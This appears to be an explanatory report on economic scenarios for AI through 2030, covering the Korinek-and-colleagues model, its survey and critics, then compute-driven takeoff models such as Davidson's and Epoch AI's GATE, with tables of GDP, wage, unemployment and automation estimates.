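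| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of work done with AI (reach × diffusion) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automated fraction of AI use | same as 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | same as 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

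The extreme case requires the share of work done with AI to double about every nine and a half months. The share doubles about every 14 months in the substantial case and every 28 months in the modest one.

Reach and diffusion affect the results only through their product, so very capable AI that few people use can have the same effect as less capable AI that most people use, if the gain per task is the same. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects rapid progress but slow diffusion, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test...* (2026).

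The evidence behind the inputs varies in quality. The 14 percent starting value comes from Claude usage in late 2025. It measures the share of each occupation's time spent on tasks for which people often use Claude at work, counting assistance at half weight. The 2030 values come from the range in a 2024 study that rated which tasks language models could feasibly do, so part of the increase in the first row reflects the change of measure. In the modest case, AI in 2030 reaches only the low end of that study's range.

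Diffusion starts at 10 percent in the scenarios, although 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose the lower number because firms that use AI tend to use it for few tasks, and only some of the time. The starting productivity gains are based on field trials and early adopters. An estimate based on conversations with Claude is much higher, at about a fivefold speed-up, and even in the extreme scenario the gains rise only part of the way to that figure by 2030.

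About half of the use of Claude's website and about three-quarters of the use of its API already looks like automation. In the United States, the creation of new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but ran at about half the pace of automation over the next thirty years. The extreme case assumes that AI creates no new tasks.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial case, AI raises total factor productivity by 2030 by approximately

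0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percent. The 0.6 is the labor share, and the next two numbers are reach and diffusion. The 0.45 is the gain per task in logarithms, which is the same as the 57 percent in the table. The calculation relies on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, which says that a cost saving raises productivity in proportion to how much the economy spends on whatever became cheaper. The exact solution is slightly lower, at 0.029.

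GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because the economy adds capital. When AI automates a task, the money that paid a worker goes to computers and other capital, and the worker can eventually do other work. If the return on capital stayed the same, businesses would want about 17 percent more capital than without AI. About 5 percentage points of that increase come from the economy being larger, and 12 from machines taking over people's work. Investors supply 13.8 percent more capital in exchange for a somewhat higher return.

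Higher productivity adds about 3 log points to GDP and extra capital adds 5.4, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The total of roughly 8 log points means GDP is 8.3 percent higher.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
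| Capital above the no-AI path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against the no-AI path | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are log changes, so 15.4 means growth of about 16.6 percent. The modest case adds ten months of normal growth by 2030, slightly more than the economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated for AI. The substantial case resembles forecasts that banks and consulting firms published in 2023. Its growth in the last year exceeds the 4.7 percent the United States reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

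Bottlenecks between tasks matter less in these scenarios than in ones that run for decades. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 and report no results for other values. If workers could change occupations freely, the paper's equations would give a GDP gain of about 43 percent in the extreme case. Lowering the elasticity to 0.3 would reduce that gain only to about 42 percent, because doubling productivity in 30 percent of work leaves the economy far below the ceiling that bottlenecks impose. Workers' difficulty in changing occupations has a much larger effect, accounting for most of the difference between 43 percent and the 32 percent in the table.

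The model also treats contract review with AI and contract review without it as different products, as hard to substitute for each other as any two tasks. In reality, a law firm that uses AI to cut its prices would take clients from firms that don't. The model leaves out this competition, so the diffusion input has to account for it.

### Where the capital would come from

The results depend heavily on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues set the capital supply elasticity at 3, which means the capital stock rises by 3 percent when the price of renting capital goes up by 1 percent. Without AI, capital earns 6.5 percent a year after depreciation, and each additional percentage point of return increases the capital stock by about 26 percent.

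They got this value by halving the long-run elasticity of about 6 in a 2022 model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, because the adjustment in that model takes decades. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. But they expect much of the new capital to be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

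| Extreme case in 2030 | Elasticity 1 | 3 (used in the paper) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Capital above the no-AI path | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
| Average wage against the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

In the substantial case, the GDP gain ranges from 6.4 to 10 percent. When capital is scarce, its owners get more of the gains from AI and workers get less, so whether AI raises or lowers the average wage depends on the elasticity.

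The extreme case needs 56 percent more capital. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so the increase is worth nearly two years of GDP, or about $65 trillion. That is roughly half of everything the US economy would produce between mid-2026 and 2030, even if it grew as fast as the extreme case assumes, and it would come on top of normal investment. At an elasticity of 1, the extra capital would still be worth about $39 trillion. The substantial case needs about $16 trillion in extra capital.

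These sums may overstate the problem. The model assumes that capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, but computers become obsolete much faster. They have to earn more each year to be worth buying, so a smaller stock of them could take over the same amount of paid work. Companies would have to replace them more often, though. Some of the money could also come from abroad.

The model doesn't include the decision to save, either. In the extreme case, the economy grows by about 15 percent a year but capital earns only 8.3 percent. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save at that return. Korinek and colleagues say the return could be substantially higher if the model linked it to growth, which they plan to do in a future version. Until then, the 32 percent gain is best read as the result if the investment can be financed.

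### Wages and unemployment

Wages diverge because AI makes cognitive work cheaper but not other work. A richer economy needs more electricians and nursing aides, but AI doesn't help them do more, so employers bid up their pay. Businesses need fewer people for cognitive work because, at an elasticity of 0.5, they don't buy enough extra work to offset the labor AI saves.

Workers can't immediately switch to the other group of occupations. In normal times, searching for a job there is only 17 percent as effective in the model as searching in their own group, a figure Korinek and colleagues estimated from US employment surveys. They lower the figure to 8 percent in the substantial case and 4 percent in the extreme case, since many people would be competing for jobs that don't exist yet, but they also assume that growing occupations advertise new jobs faster in those cases. Michigan Public reports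 that in the extreme case, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones.

How much of the damage is unemployment depends on how fast cognitive wages fall. The paper assumes that the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would give every cognitive worker a job halves each year. The next table shows the extreme case with wages adjusting at other speeds.

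| Time for the wage gap to halve | Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | Cognitive unemployment | GDP above the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (wages adjust at once) | −42.2% | 2.6% | 36.6% |
| 1 year | −11.5% | 17.9% | 32.4% |
| About 7 years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 29.2% |

Wage rigidity therefore makes a large difference to cognitive workers but a fairly small one to GDP.

In the extreme case, workers as a group earn almost exactly as much as they would without AI, because their share of income is 45 percent instead of 60 percent but the economy is a third larger. All of the additional income goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would be without AI. Workers in cognitive occupations earn 31 percent less than they would without AI, and workers in other occupations together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

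Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues say that compensation for technological change has never been attempted on this scale. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, argues that this overstates the difficulty. Young people can train as nurses instead of accountants, and retiring accountants don't need to retrain, though Tabarrok concedes that this won't help much by 2030. Governments could also shift taxes from labor to consumption. Tabarrok calculates that a shift worth 5 percent of GDP would give workers net relief of 2.75 percent of GDP, and notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. Both figures are less than a third of the 9 percent needed.

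Tabarrok also ran the explorer's code out to ten years and found that only the modest case would then require a net transfer to workers as a whole. But in the added years, robots might be doing much of the work that the model assigns to people.

Slower AI progress isn't necessarily easier on workers. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial case's reach, diffusion and gains with the extreme case's automation and poor job prospects, and set the capital supply elasticity at 1. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but workers lose income worth 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Protecting the income of cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP. The three main scenarios don't show this possibility because their effects on jobs worsen only as AI advances faster.

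### Why research adds so little

AI also speeds up research in the model, but by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent above the no-AI path in the extreme scenario and 0.2 percent above it in the substantial one. Research receives 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 and 4.1 percent by 2030 in every scenario, so AI adds to research only by making the economy larger.

With GDP 32 percent higher, the research budget is also 32 percent higher, but only at the end of the period. The stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent in the last year of the extreme case, compared with the normal 1.67 percent. Because new ideas get harder to find, keeping the budget 32 percent higher forever would raise the stock of ideas to only about 10 percent above the no-AI path, and that would take decades.

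In the model, research makes people more productive at everything they do, but it doesn't automate tasks or improve AI's performance on them. Korinek and colleagues instead treat progress in AI as an input. In the extreme case, for example, the gain per task rises from 57 to 123 percent. Anthropic writes that this case would probably require AI that improves itself. The small research effect is therefore a poor measure of how much AI research could contribute to growth, because most of that contribution is already in the assumptions.

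The paper describes its research effects as a likely lower bound because it leaves out the feedback that can make growth explosive in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

### The survey

Korinek and colleagues also wanted to know which scenario fits what ordinary people expect of AI. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for them in August 2026. It asked when AI will match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people will use AI at work, how much time AI saves, whether AI will work alone, and how long someone who loses a job to AI will take to find work in a new occupation.

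The researchers converted each answer into an input for the model. For example, the median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The researchers counted that as 71 percent of cognitive work, to allow for some work that has to happen in person. Cognitive occupations make up 62 percent of employment, so AI could manage 44 percent of all tasks. If a respondent said AI would halve the time a task takes, the researchers counted that as a doubling of productivity.

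| Input | Median answer | Substantial case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 44% | 30% |
| Diffusion | 40% | 40% |
| Productivity gain per task | about 55% | 57% |
| Automated fraction of AI use | 47% | 75% |
| Time to find work in a new occupation | about 8 months | about 6 months |

They then ran the model separately on each person's answers. The median GDP gain by 2030 was 8.6 percent, with growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, all close to the substantial case. The middle half of the GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent. (The explorer gives a gain of 10 percent for the typical respondent, probably because it runs the model once on the median answers.) About a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme case.

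Only 3,259 people gave usable answers to all five questions. Many were unsure about at least one, and Morning Consult had randomly assigned some respondents to questions about 2027, so the researchers couldn't use their answers for the 2030 scenarios.

The growth figures come from the model. None of the respondents forecast GDP, although Michigan Public reports that the average respondent "projects a significant boost in productivity and economic growth". The survey also asked about time savings from *today's* AI, but the model uses the answers as the gain in 2030, so its results are too low if AI keeps improving.

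Another answer suggests that they could be too high. Asked about their own jobs, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able by 2030 to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their working hours, far less than the 71 percent from the list of eight tasks. Using 27 percent would put the share of all tasks within AI's reach at about 17 percent, below even the modest case. With the other median answers unchanged, the paper's equations would then give a GDP gain of about 4 percent instead of 10. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI could do, or the eight tasks may not represent that work well.

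### Omissions and criticism

The model's largest omission is robots. If they advanced quickly, growth could be faster than in the extreme case, and the electricians and construction workers whose wages rise sharply in that case would face competition from machines too. The model also leaves out continuing improvements in machines people already used before 2024.

The model also leaves out weak demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that it calculates what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. In the extreme case, unemployment is higher than at its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and all of the extra income goes to owners of capital, who tend to spend less of it. Lower spending could cause further layoffs. But building tens of trillions of dollars' worth of capital would create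 a lot of demand while it lasted, so overheating is as real a possibility as a slump in the first few years.

The model has no business cycles, financial crises, government responses or catastrophes caused by AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that the model also leaves out political obstacles, such as opposition to data centers or demands to pause AI development. Any of these could prevent the extreme case even if AI were capable enough to produce it.

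Eighteen economists commented on an early draft, including Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer. Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several said AI may raise the return on capital, and several said wages in the occupations AI affects most may diverge from wages elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues added both effects to the model.

Other criticisms remain open. Some reviewers questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. In the model, these occupations can't grow as a share of employment, because AI never creates more tasks than it automates and lower costs never raise demand enough to make up for the labor saved. No change to the scenarios' inputs will make cheaper software lead to more jobs for programmers.

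Some reviewers thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others noted that it doesn't track individual workers, so it gives only a rough idea of what losing a job costs them. In the model, a former accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Several wanted Anthropic to make clearer that the model excludes the extra demand from building data centers. Anthropic agrees that many of these are limitations and plans to address many of them in later versions.

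### Telling the scenarios apart

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are increasing. The paper's formulas put the share of work done with AI at the start of 2028 at about 2 percent in the modest case, 4 percent in the substantial case and 7 percent in the extreme case. GDP would be above the no-AI path by about 1 percent, 2.5 percent and 7 percent, respectively. The increase in the extreme case would be hard to miss, but a recession or an oil shock could easily hide the increase in the other two.

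The usual adoption figures don't measure the share of work done with AI. Nolan concludes that the economy seems to be on a slower path, citing data from the payments company Ramp. In that data, 56.1 percent of businesses were paying for AI in August, only 0.4 percentage points more than a month earlier. But a company counts as an adopter whether its staff use AI for one task or for hundreds. In the extreme case, most of the increase in that share of work could come from companies that already pay for AI.

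## Simulations that link AI compute to the economy

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios take AI's abilities in 2030 as given. Other models calculate those abilities from investment in AI. In these models, investment buys chips and research, which increase the computing power available for AI. With more computing power, AI can do more of the economy's tasks. This automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

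These models measure effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If a better algorithm needs half as many operations to train an equally good AI, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Newer simulations build on one that Davidson published in 2023 and reuse two of its inputs. One is the effective compute needed to train AGI. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 FLOP, about 20 billion times as much as the largest training run at the start of 2025. The estimate comes from comparisons with the human brain and is extremely uncertain. Cotra estimated in 2020 that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, so Davidson's figure allows for AGI needing a trillion times as much computation as that.

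The other input is the gap between the compute needed to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as 20 percent automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the economy goes from 20 percent to full automation in four years. If full automation takes only 100 times as much, the transition lasts two years, and workers and governments have half as long to adapt.

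AI reaches full automation in 2040 with Davidson's best guesses and in 2027 with more aggressive settings, according to *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum. The date also depends on less prominent inputs, such as an exponent that describes how well researchers can work in parallel. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years in the best-guess case.

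In later work, Davidson assumes somewhat lower returns to chip research. His model with Houlden leaves out the wider economy and focuses on software.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous; Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the world economy that covers all tasks, including physical ones. Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier models at showing how money earned from AI pays for new chip factories.

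### From money to effective compute

In GATE, effective compute is the product of two things:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Better software improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only once someone has bought the new chips. Research improves both, at the rate

g = θ × (research spending)^λ / (current efficiency)^φ

This is the idea production function used for AI research, with money in place of researchers and φ (phi) in place of β. Erdil and colleagues set λ at 0.14 for both chips and software. They start from an exponent of 0.4, estimated for people who improved the chess program Stockfish, and cut it by about two-thirds because a bigger budget doesn't buy proportionally more research. With λ at 0.14, doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent, and doubling the speed takes about 140 times as much money.

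In the model, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years at the start of 2025, and software efficiency doubles every 16 months. Studies of language models find that software improves about twice as fast as that, but Epoch AI expects progress toward automating every task to be slower than progress on particular benchmarks. Together, the default rates cut the cost of effective compute by a little over half each year. With the faster software progress that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume, the cost would fall by about three-quarters each year.

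In the model, chip and software progress slows as it approaches physical and mathematical limits. By default, chips can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software at most 10,000 times. Software improves half as fast once it is 100 times better, which is halfway to its limit on a logarithmic scale. The software limit is close to a guess. Erdil and colleagues considered estimates that would allow a ten-billionfold improvement, based on image recognition, or a trillionfold one, based on the brain. They chose a much lower limit, partly because software has improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and could plausibly do so again.

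The paper and the online documentation also differ on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The documentation gives the ratio of λ to φ for software as 1.25, but the paper's exponents, 0.14 and 0.32, give a ratio of 0.44. If research spending stays the same, a tenfold improvement in software slows further progress by about half with the paper's numbers and by about a quarter with the documentation's.

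The economy can also buy more chips, but not quickly. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized equipment, so costs in GATE rise steeply with the speed of expansion. If the economy adds as many chips in one year as already exist, each new chip costs ten times the normal price, and if it adds twice as many, each costs 39 times the normal price. Epoch AI chose this steepness by judgment, setting it well above the usual value for ordinary capital. About 30 percent of computing capacity in the model also wears out each year, a rate based on how often chips failed in the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

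### From effective compute to automated tasks

Companies can use effective compute either to train AI or to run it. A model needs to be trained only once, because a company can then copy it for almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. Running compute can partly replace training compute, because a model can do harder tasks if it works on a problem for longer or tries many solutions and keeps the best one. In GATE, running a model with 100 times as much compute is as good as training it with 10 times as much. This works up to 100,000 times the normal running compute, which lets the model do tasks that would otherwise need a training run about 316 times as large.

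The model then converts training compute into automation. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and that share stays constant until effective training compute passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points until AI can do all tasks. Full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, a central estimate that Epoch AI takes from Cotra, and users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41.

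The threshold also depends on an input that Epoch AI calls the FLOP gap fraction. Its default is 55 percent, meaning that new automation happens in the last 55 percent of the distance, on a logarithmic scale, between the compute used in the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the training compute needed for full automation. Epoch AI based this number on the reasoning that AI could begin to automate much more of the economy after about another decade of growth in training compute, and it describes the evidence as weak.

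An AI worker is enough running AI to match one person at a task, and it needs more chips for harder tasks. Epoch AI bases the computing needs of the easiest task on early software for recognizing printed characters, and sets those of the hardest at about 30 times an estimate of the brain's computing power. The table applies the paper's formulas to the default values, with chips at 2025 prices.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest training run (start of 2025 = 1) | Chips per AI worker on the hardest of these tasks, at first | The same, after enough further training |
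|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,800 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| 50% | 100,000 | $3.2 million | $32 |
| 70% | 2 million | $200 million | $2,000 |
| 100% | 200 million | $100 billion | $1 million |

In GATE, using AI for a task can be extremely expensive when AI first becomes able to do it. Nobody would spend $200 million on chips to replace one worker, so AI does a smaller share of tasks than it could. But each further tenfold increase in training compute makes these tasks 100 times cheaper to run, and most of the easier half of all work ends up costing almost nothing for AI to do.

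This estimate of running costs is much more optimistic than Binder's average of about $3,300 of computing per worker. It is also hard to test, because the low costs apply to AI trained with far more compute than anyone has used.

### Output and saving

World output in GATE is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where W is the combined work of people and AI, K is all capital other than AI computing, and A is TFP. Land and natural resources play no role unless the user adds them. TFP never changes, so AI raises output only by adding workers.

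W combines tasks through the same CES formula as other task models. The elasticity of substitution is about 0.61, a midpoint from economy-wide estimates ranging from 0.45 to 0.87. In the tasks AI can do, an AI worker is a perfect substitute for a person. People who lose their tasks to AI immediately move to the remaining ones, though users can instead assume that nobody ever moves.

That choice matters as much as the elasticity. The next table shows the increase in output when automation rises from 30 to 40 percent of tasks, assuming AI does the automated work almost for free and ordinary capital stays the same.

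| Elasticity of substitution | Workers move freely | Workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (default) | 29% | 17% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 15% | 4% |
| 0.17 (lowest GATE allows) | 13% | 2% |

If workers can move freely between tasks, even very strong bottlenecks leave a large gain, because displaced workers go to the tasks that are holding output back. If they can't move, strong bottlenecks remove nearly all of the gain. Real workers fall between these extremes, and ten percentage points of automation in one year would leave them little time to retrain.

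GATE has an imaginary planner instead of companies, prices and wages. Each year, the planner decides how much of world output people consume and how much goes into chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides effective compute between training and running AI. It aims to maximize well-being over time, counting well-being next year about 5 percent less than the same well-being today. The η from Korinek and Suh's growth formula is 1.45 in GATE instead of 2, so the planner is more willing to give up consumption now for more later.

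Ordinary capital also gets more expensive when the economy adds it quickly, but much less so than chips. Increasing it by a tenth in one year costs 5 percent more than normal, and doubling it costs 50 percent more. (According to Epoch AI's documentation, an economy that invests an amount equal to its whole capital stock in one year loses about 70 percent of the money to these costs. The formula gives 27 percent.)

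These equations are too hard to solve by hand, so a program starts with a guess at the best plan for the next 160 years, expressed as 800 numbers, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers to raise total well-being. It sometimes settles on a poor plan, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change an input slightly and see whether the result still holds.

### What the default settings produce

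In the default simulation, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24 percent of world output (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). Most of this money buys automation that pays off only years later. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would shift much of that income to AI, so reaching it even one year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

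World output then grows by 23 percent in 2027. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, puts growth during the roughly decade-long period of automation at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent, or 6 to 60 percent a year. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a blog post about the model, summarizes the default result as roughly 30 percent additional growth a year.

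Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They present GATE as a guide to how the parts of the economy interact, and they conclude from it that growth accelerates more easily than they had expected and that the world may be investing far too little in AI.

To test the first lesson, they switched on three optional obstacles together: AI developers underestimate the benefits of research because many of them go to others, investors initially see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. Simulated growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

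Potlogea and Ho conclude that people overrate bottlenecks, but their cautious version keeps the default elasticity of 0.61. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 and workers who can't move, the step from 30 to 40 percent automation adds 4 percent to output before any new investment, compared with 17 percent at the default elasticity. Potlogea and Ho's test therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that the obstacles they chose don't prevent a boom when bottlenecks are moderately strong.

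### How the inputs shift the dates

Epoch AI finds that the most important inputs are the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to research on chips and on software. The first two determine how much automation a given amount of compute makes possible, and the returns to research determine how expensive the compute is.

The table leaves out the planner's spending boom so that the effect of the first two is easier to see. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing tenfold every two years, or 100,000-fold per decade. If that trend continued and software efficiency kept doubling every 16 months, GATE's automation function would give the dates in the first row. Each of the other rows changes one input.

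| Change from the default | AI starts to master new tasks | It can do half of all tasks | It can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Full automation takes 10^33 FLOP | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Full automation takes 10^41 FLOP | 2031 | 2036 | 2042 |
| FLOP gap fraction of 40% | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Software doubles every 8 months | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |

These dates are for when AI can do a task at any cost. In the default case, the same trends would take about another three and a half years to make the newest tasks cheap. The dates also don't account for software progress slowing near its limit, which would push the later dates back.

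A smaller FLOP gap makes automation start later but finish at the same time, so the change is more sudden. The compute requirement has a larger effect on when automation finishes. The highest requirement Epoch AI allows is 100 million times the lowest, but it delays full automation by only eleven years because compute grows exponentially.

The planner narrows the differences further by spending more. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried different inputs in the online version. Lowering the FLOP gap fraction from 55 to 40 percent delayed the jump in growth by one year, from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic inputs the tool allowed, growth still reached 10 percent in 2030. Benzell objected that a useful scenario tool should let people explore a future in which growth doesn't take off.

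Adjustment costs limit the planner more directly than bottlenecks do. If they raise chip prices tenfold, $25 trillion buys only as many chips as $2.5 trillion would at the normal price. Users can make these costs rise even more steeply, or double the time the industry takes to expand. Slower compute growth delays every later step in the loop but doesn't change how much work AI could eventually do.

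### GATE's first two years

GATE's simulation begins in 2025, so its first two years are almost over. The planner in the simulation spends far more than people actually did. Epoch AI described investment of more than 10 percent of world output as about a 50-fold increase over current levels, which implies that actual investment was then around 0.2 percent. Even the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project, if spent in a single year, would have been a fiftieth of the $25 trillion in the simulation.

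Growth of 23 percent in 2027 would have to begin within weeks. The IMF's forecast for the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is a tenth of that. Before discussing the paper, Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of world growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and their estimates barely changed afterward. Benzell pointed out that growth this fast would require large gains in nearly every sector, including mining by hand and cleaning, and that better software can't deliver those gains in two years.

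GATE calculates investment, whereas Korinek and colleagues' scenarios treat the use of AI as an assumption. The model uses the compute needed for automation and the cost of chips to calculate that people should invest 24 percent of output. People didn't invest that much, which is evidence against some part of the model, even though Epoch AI never offered the figure as a forecast.

The gap between modeled and actual investment could arise because the model's planner, unlike real investors, knows exactly how much compute full automation takes and collects all of the benefits. Automation may also be harder than the default inputs imply, and investors may have noticed. Potlogea and Ho mention both possibilities, along with fear of future taxes or regulation, and say they can't identify the main cause. They still take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. Someone who trusts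 investors more than the model could instead conclude that the model overstates how much investment is worthwhile.

Switching on the model's optional obstacles doesn't close the gap between simulated and actual investment. Assuming that the benefits of research are underestimated barely changes simulated investment in 2025. Adding investors' doubts about automation lowers it from 24 to about 15 percent of output, still roughly 75 times the actual level.

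The growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are much weaker evidence about the automation function. On the trend in the table's first row, AI automates no new tasks until 2028, so without the planner's boom the function would produce ordinary growth until then. A requirement as low as 10^33 FLOP already looks less likely, because under it new automation would have started in early 2026. But running costs are so high at first that a slow start would be hard to see in world output.

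Actual computing capacity has grown quickly without the trillions of dollars that the planner invests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The number of chips shipped rose by 65 percent from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

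By GATE's figure for the H100, that one quarter's shipments can perform about 6 × 10^28 operations a year. GATE's default for all the compute available to run AI at the start of 2025 is 10^28. Erdil and colleagues deliberately set it about ten times lower than estimates of the world's total, because much of that hardware would be doing other things. A simulation restarted today would need a much higher starting value, which would make AI workers more plentiful from the beginning, though not more capable.

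### Objections and replies

Epoch AI obtained detailed reviews of GATE from economists and AI researchers. In a review that Epoch published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of chips and software and recommended publishing the paper. Golub's main worry was that GATE uses a single fixed number, an elasticity, to describe how tasks depend on one another. For example, AI that does routine work for an experienced lawyer makes the lawyer more valuable, but better AI could later replace or supervise the same lawyer. A fixed elasticity can't represent this reversal, and Golub thought allowing for it might change many of the results.

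Benzell and Fradkin also point out that the model assumes every pair of tasks is equally hard to substitute for each other, even trimming hedges and driving buses. Most tasks may be fairly easy to substitute for each other while a few are nearly impossible to do without, and those few would limit growth. Benzell therefore suggests choosing a lower elasticity than the evidence for an average pair of tasks would support. Erdil and colleagues accept that using one constant is a simplification and name richer patterns of bottlenecks as future work.

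Critics object to the model's use of a single planner. A planner would train each new model once, while competing companies train similar models in parallel. Benzell suggests dividing training compute by five to account for five leading companies, but this would delay automation by only about a year at the rates in the table. Companies also can't collect all the benefits of their inventions, which should make them invest less than a planner would. Golub adds that companies don't bear all of the harm either, such as the risk of AI-enabled weapons, so it isn't clear that society would want more AI research than it gets.

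Saving is probably the planner's least realistic decision. Real saving would depend on who receives the income from AI and on government deficits, but GATE bases saving on one household's preferences. A year earlier, Benzell had told Tamay Besiroglu, one of the model's developers, to let users set the saving rate themselves. This simple change would have let users see what happens if the world never saves a quarter of its output for AI.

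Epoch AI defends using a planner by arguing that modeling real markets would require many arbitrary choices about how AI companies compete, and that a planner at least provides a benchmark for what the technology would allow. Golub agrees this is a reasonable starting point but wanted the paper to add taxes and subsidies, which could change the dates considerably and which governments would ask about.

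GATE's most serious omission for the early years is physical equipment. The model assumes that AI can do manual work as soon as its training is large enough, even if no one has built robots for it. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes some results unrealistic. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that the model also ignores regulation, law and social resistance, which would matter most without a sudden takeoff.

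Other omissions make growth too slow. Only chips and AI software improve in GATE, so medicine, farming and manufacturing methods stay as they were in 2025. Erdil and colleagues left out wider technological progress partly because it can make future consumption infinite, which makes their method of choosing the best plan fail. AI also doesn't take part directly in AI research. It can raise research budgets by making the world richer, but with λ at 0.14, a much larger budget helps only a little. The software explosion that Davidson and Houlden study therefore can't happen in GATE unless the whole economy grows at about 1,000 percent a year.

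Potlogea and Ho reply to skeptics that criticism from both directions should make people less confident in either extreme. They find it hard to justify near certainty that explosive growth won't happen this century, or that it will be possible. That is a fair point, but errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, because they can matter at different times. The simulation leaves out robots and regulations, which matter most in the first years, when they would make growth slower than simulated. It also leaves out inventions, which matter more later.

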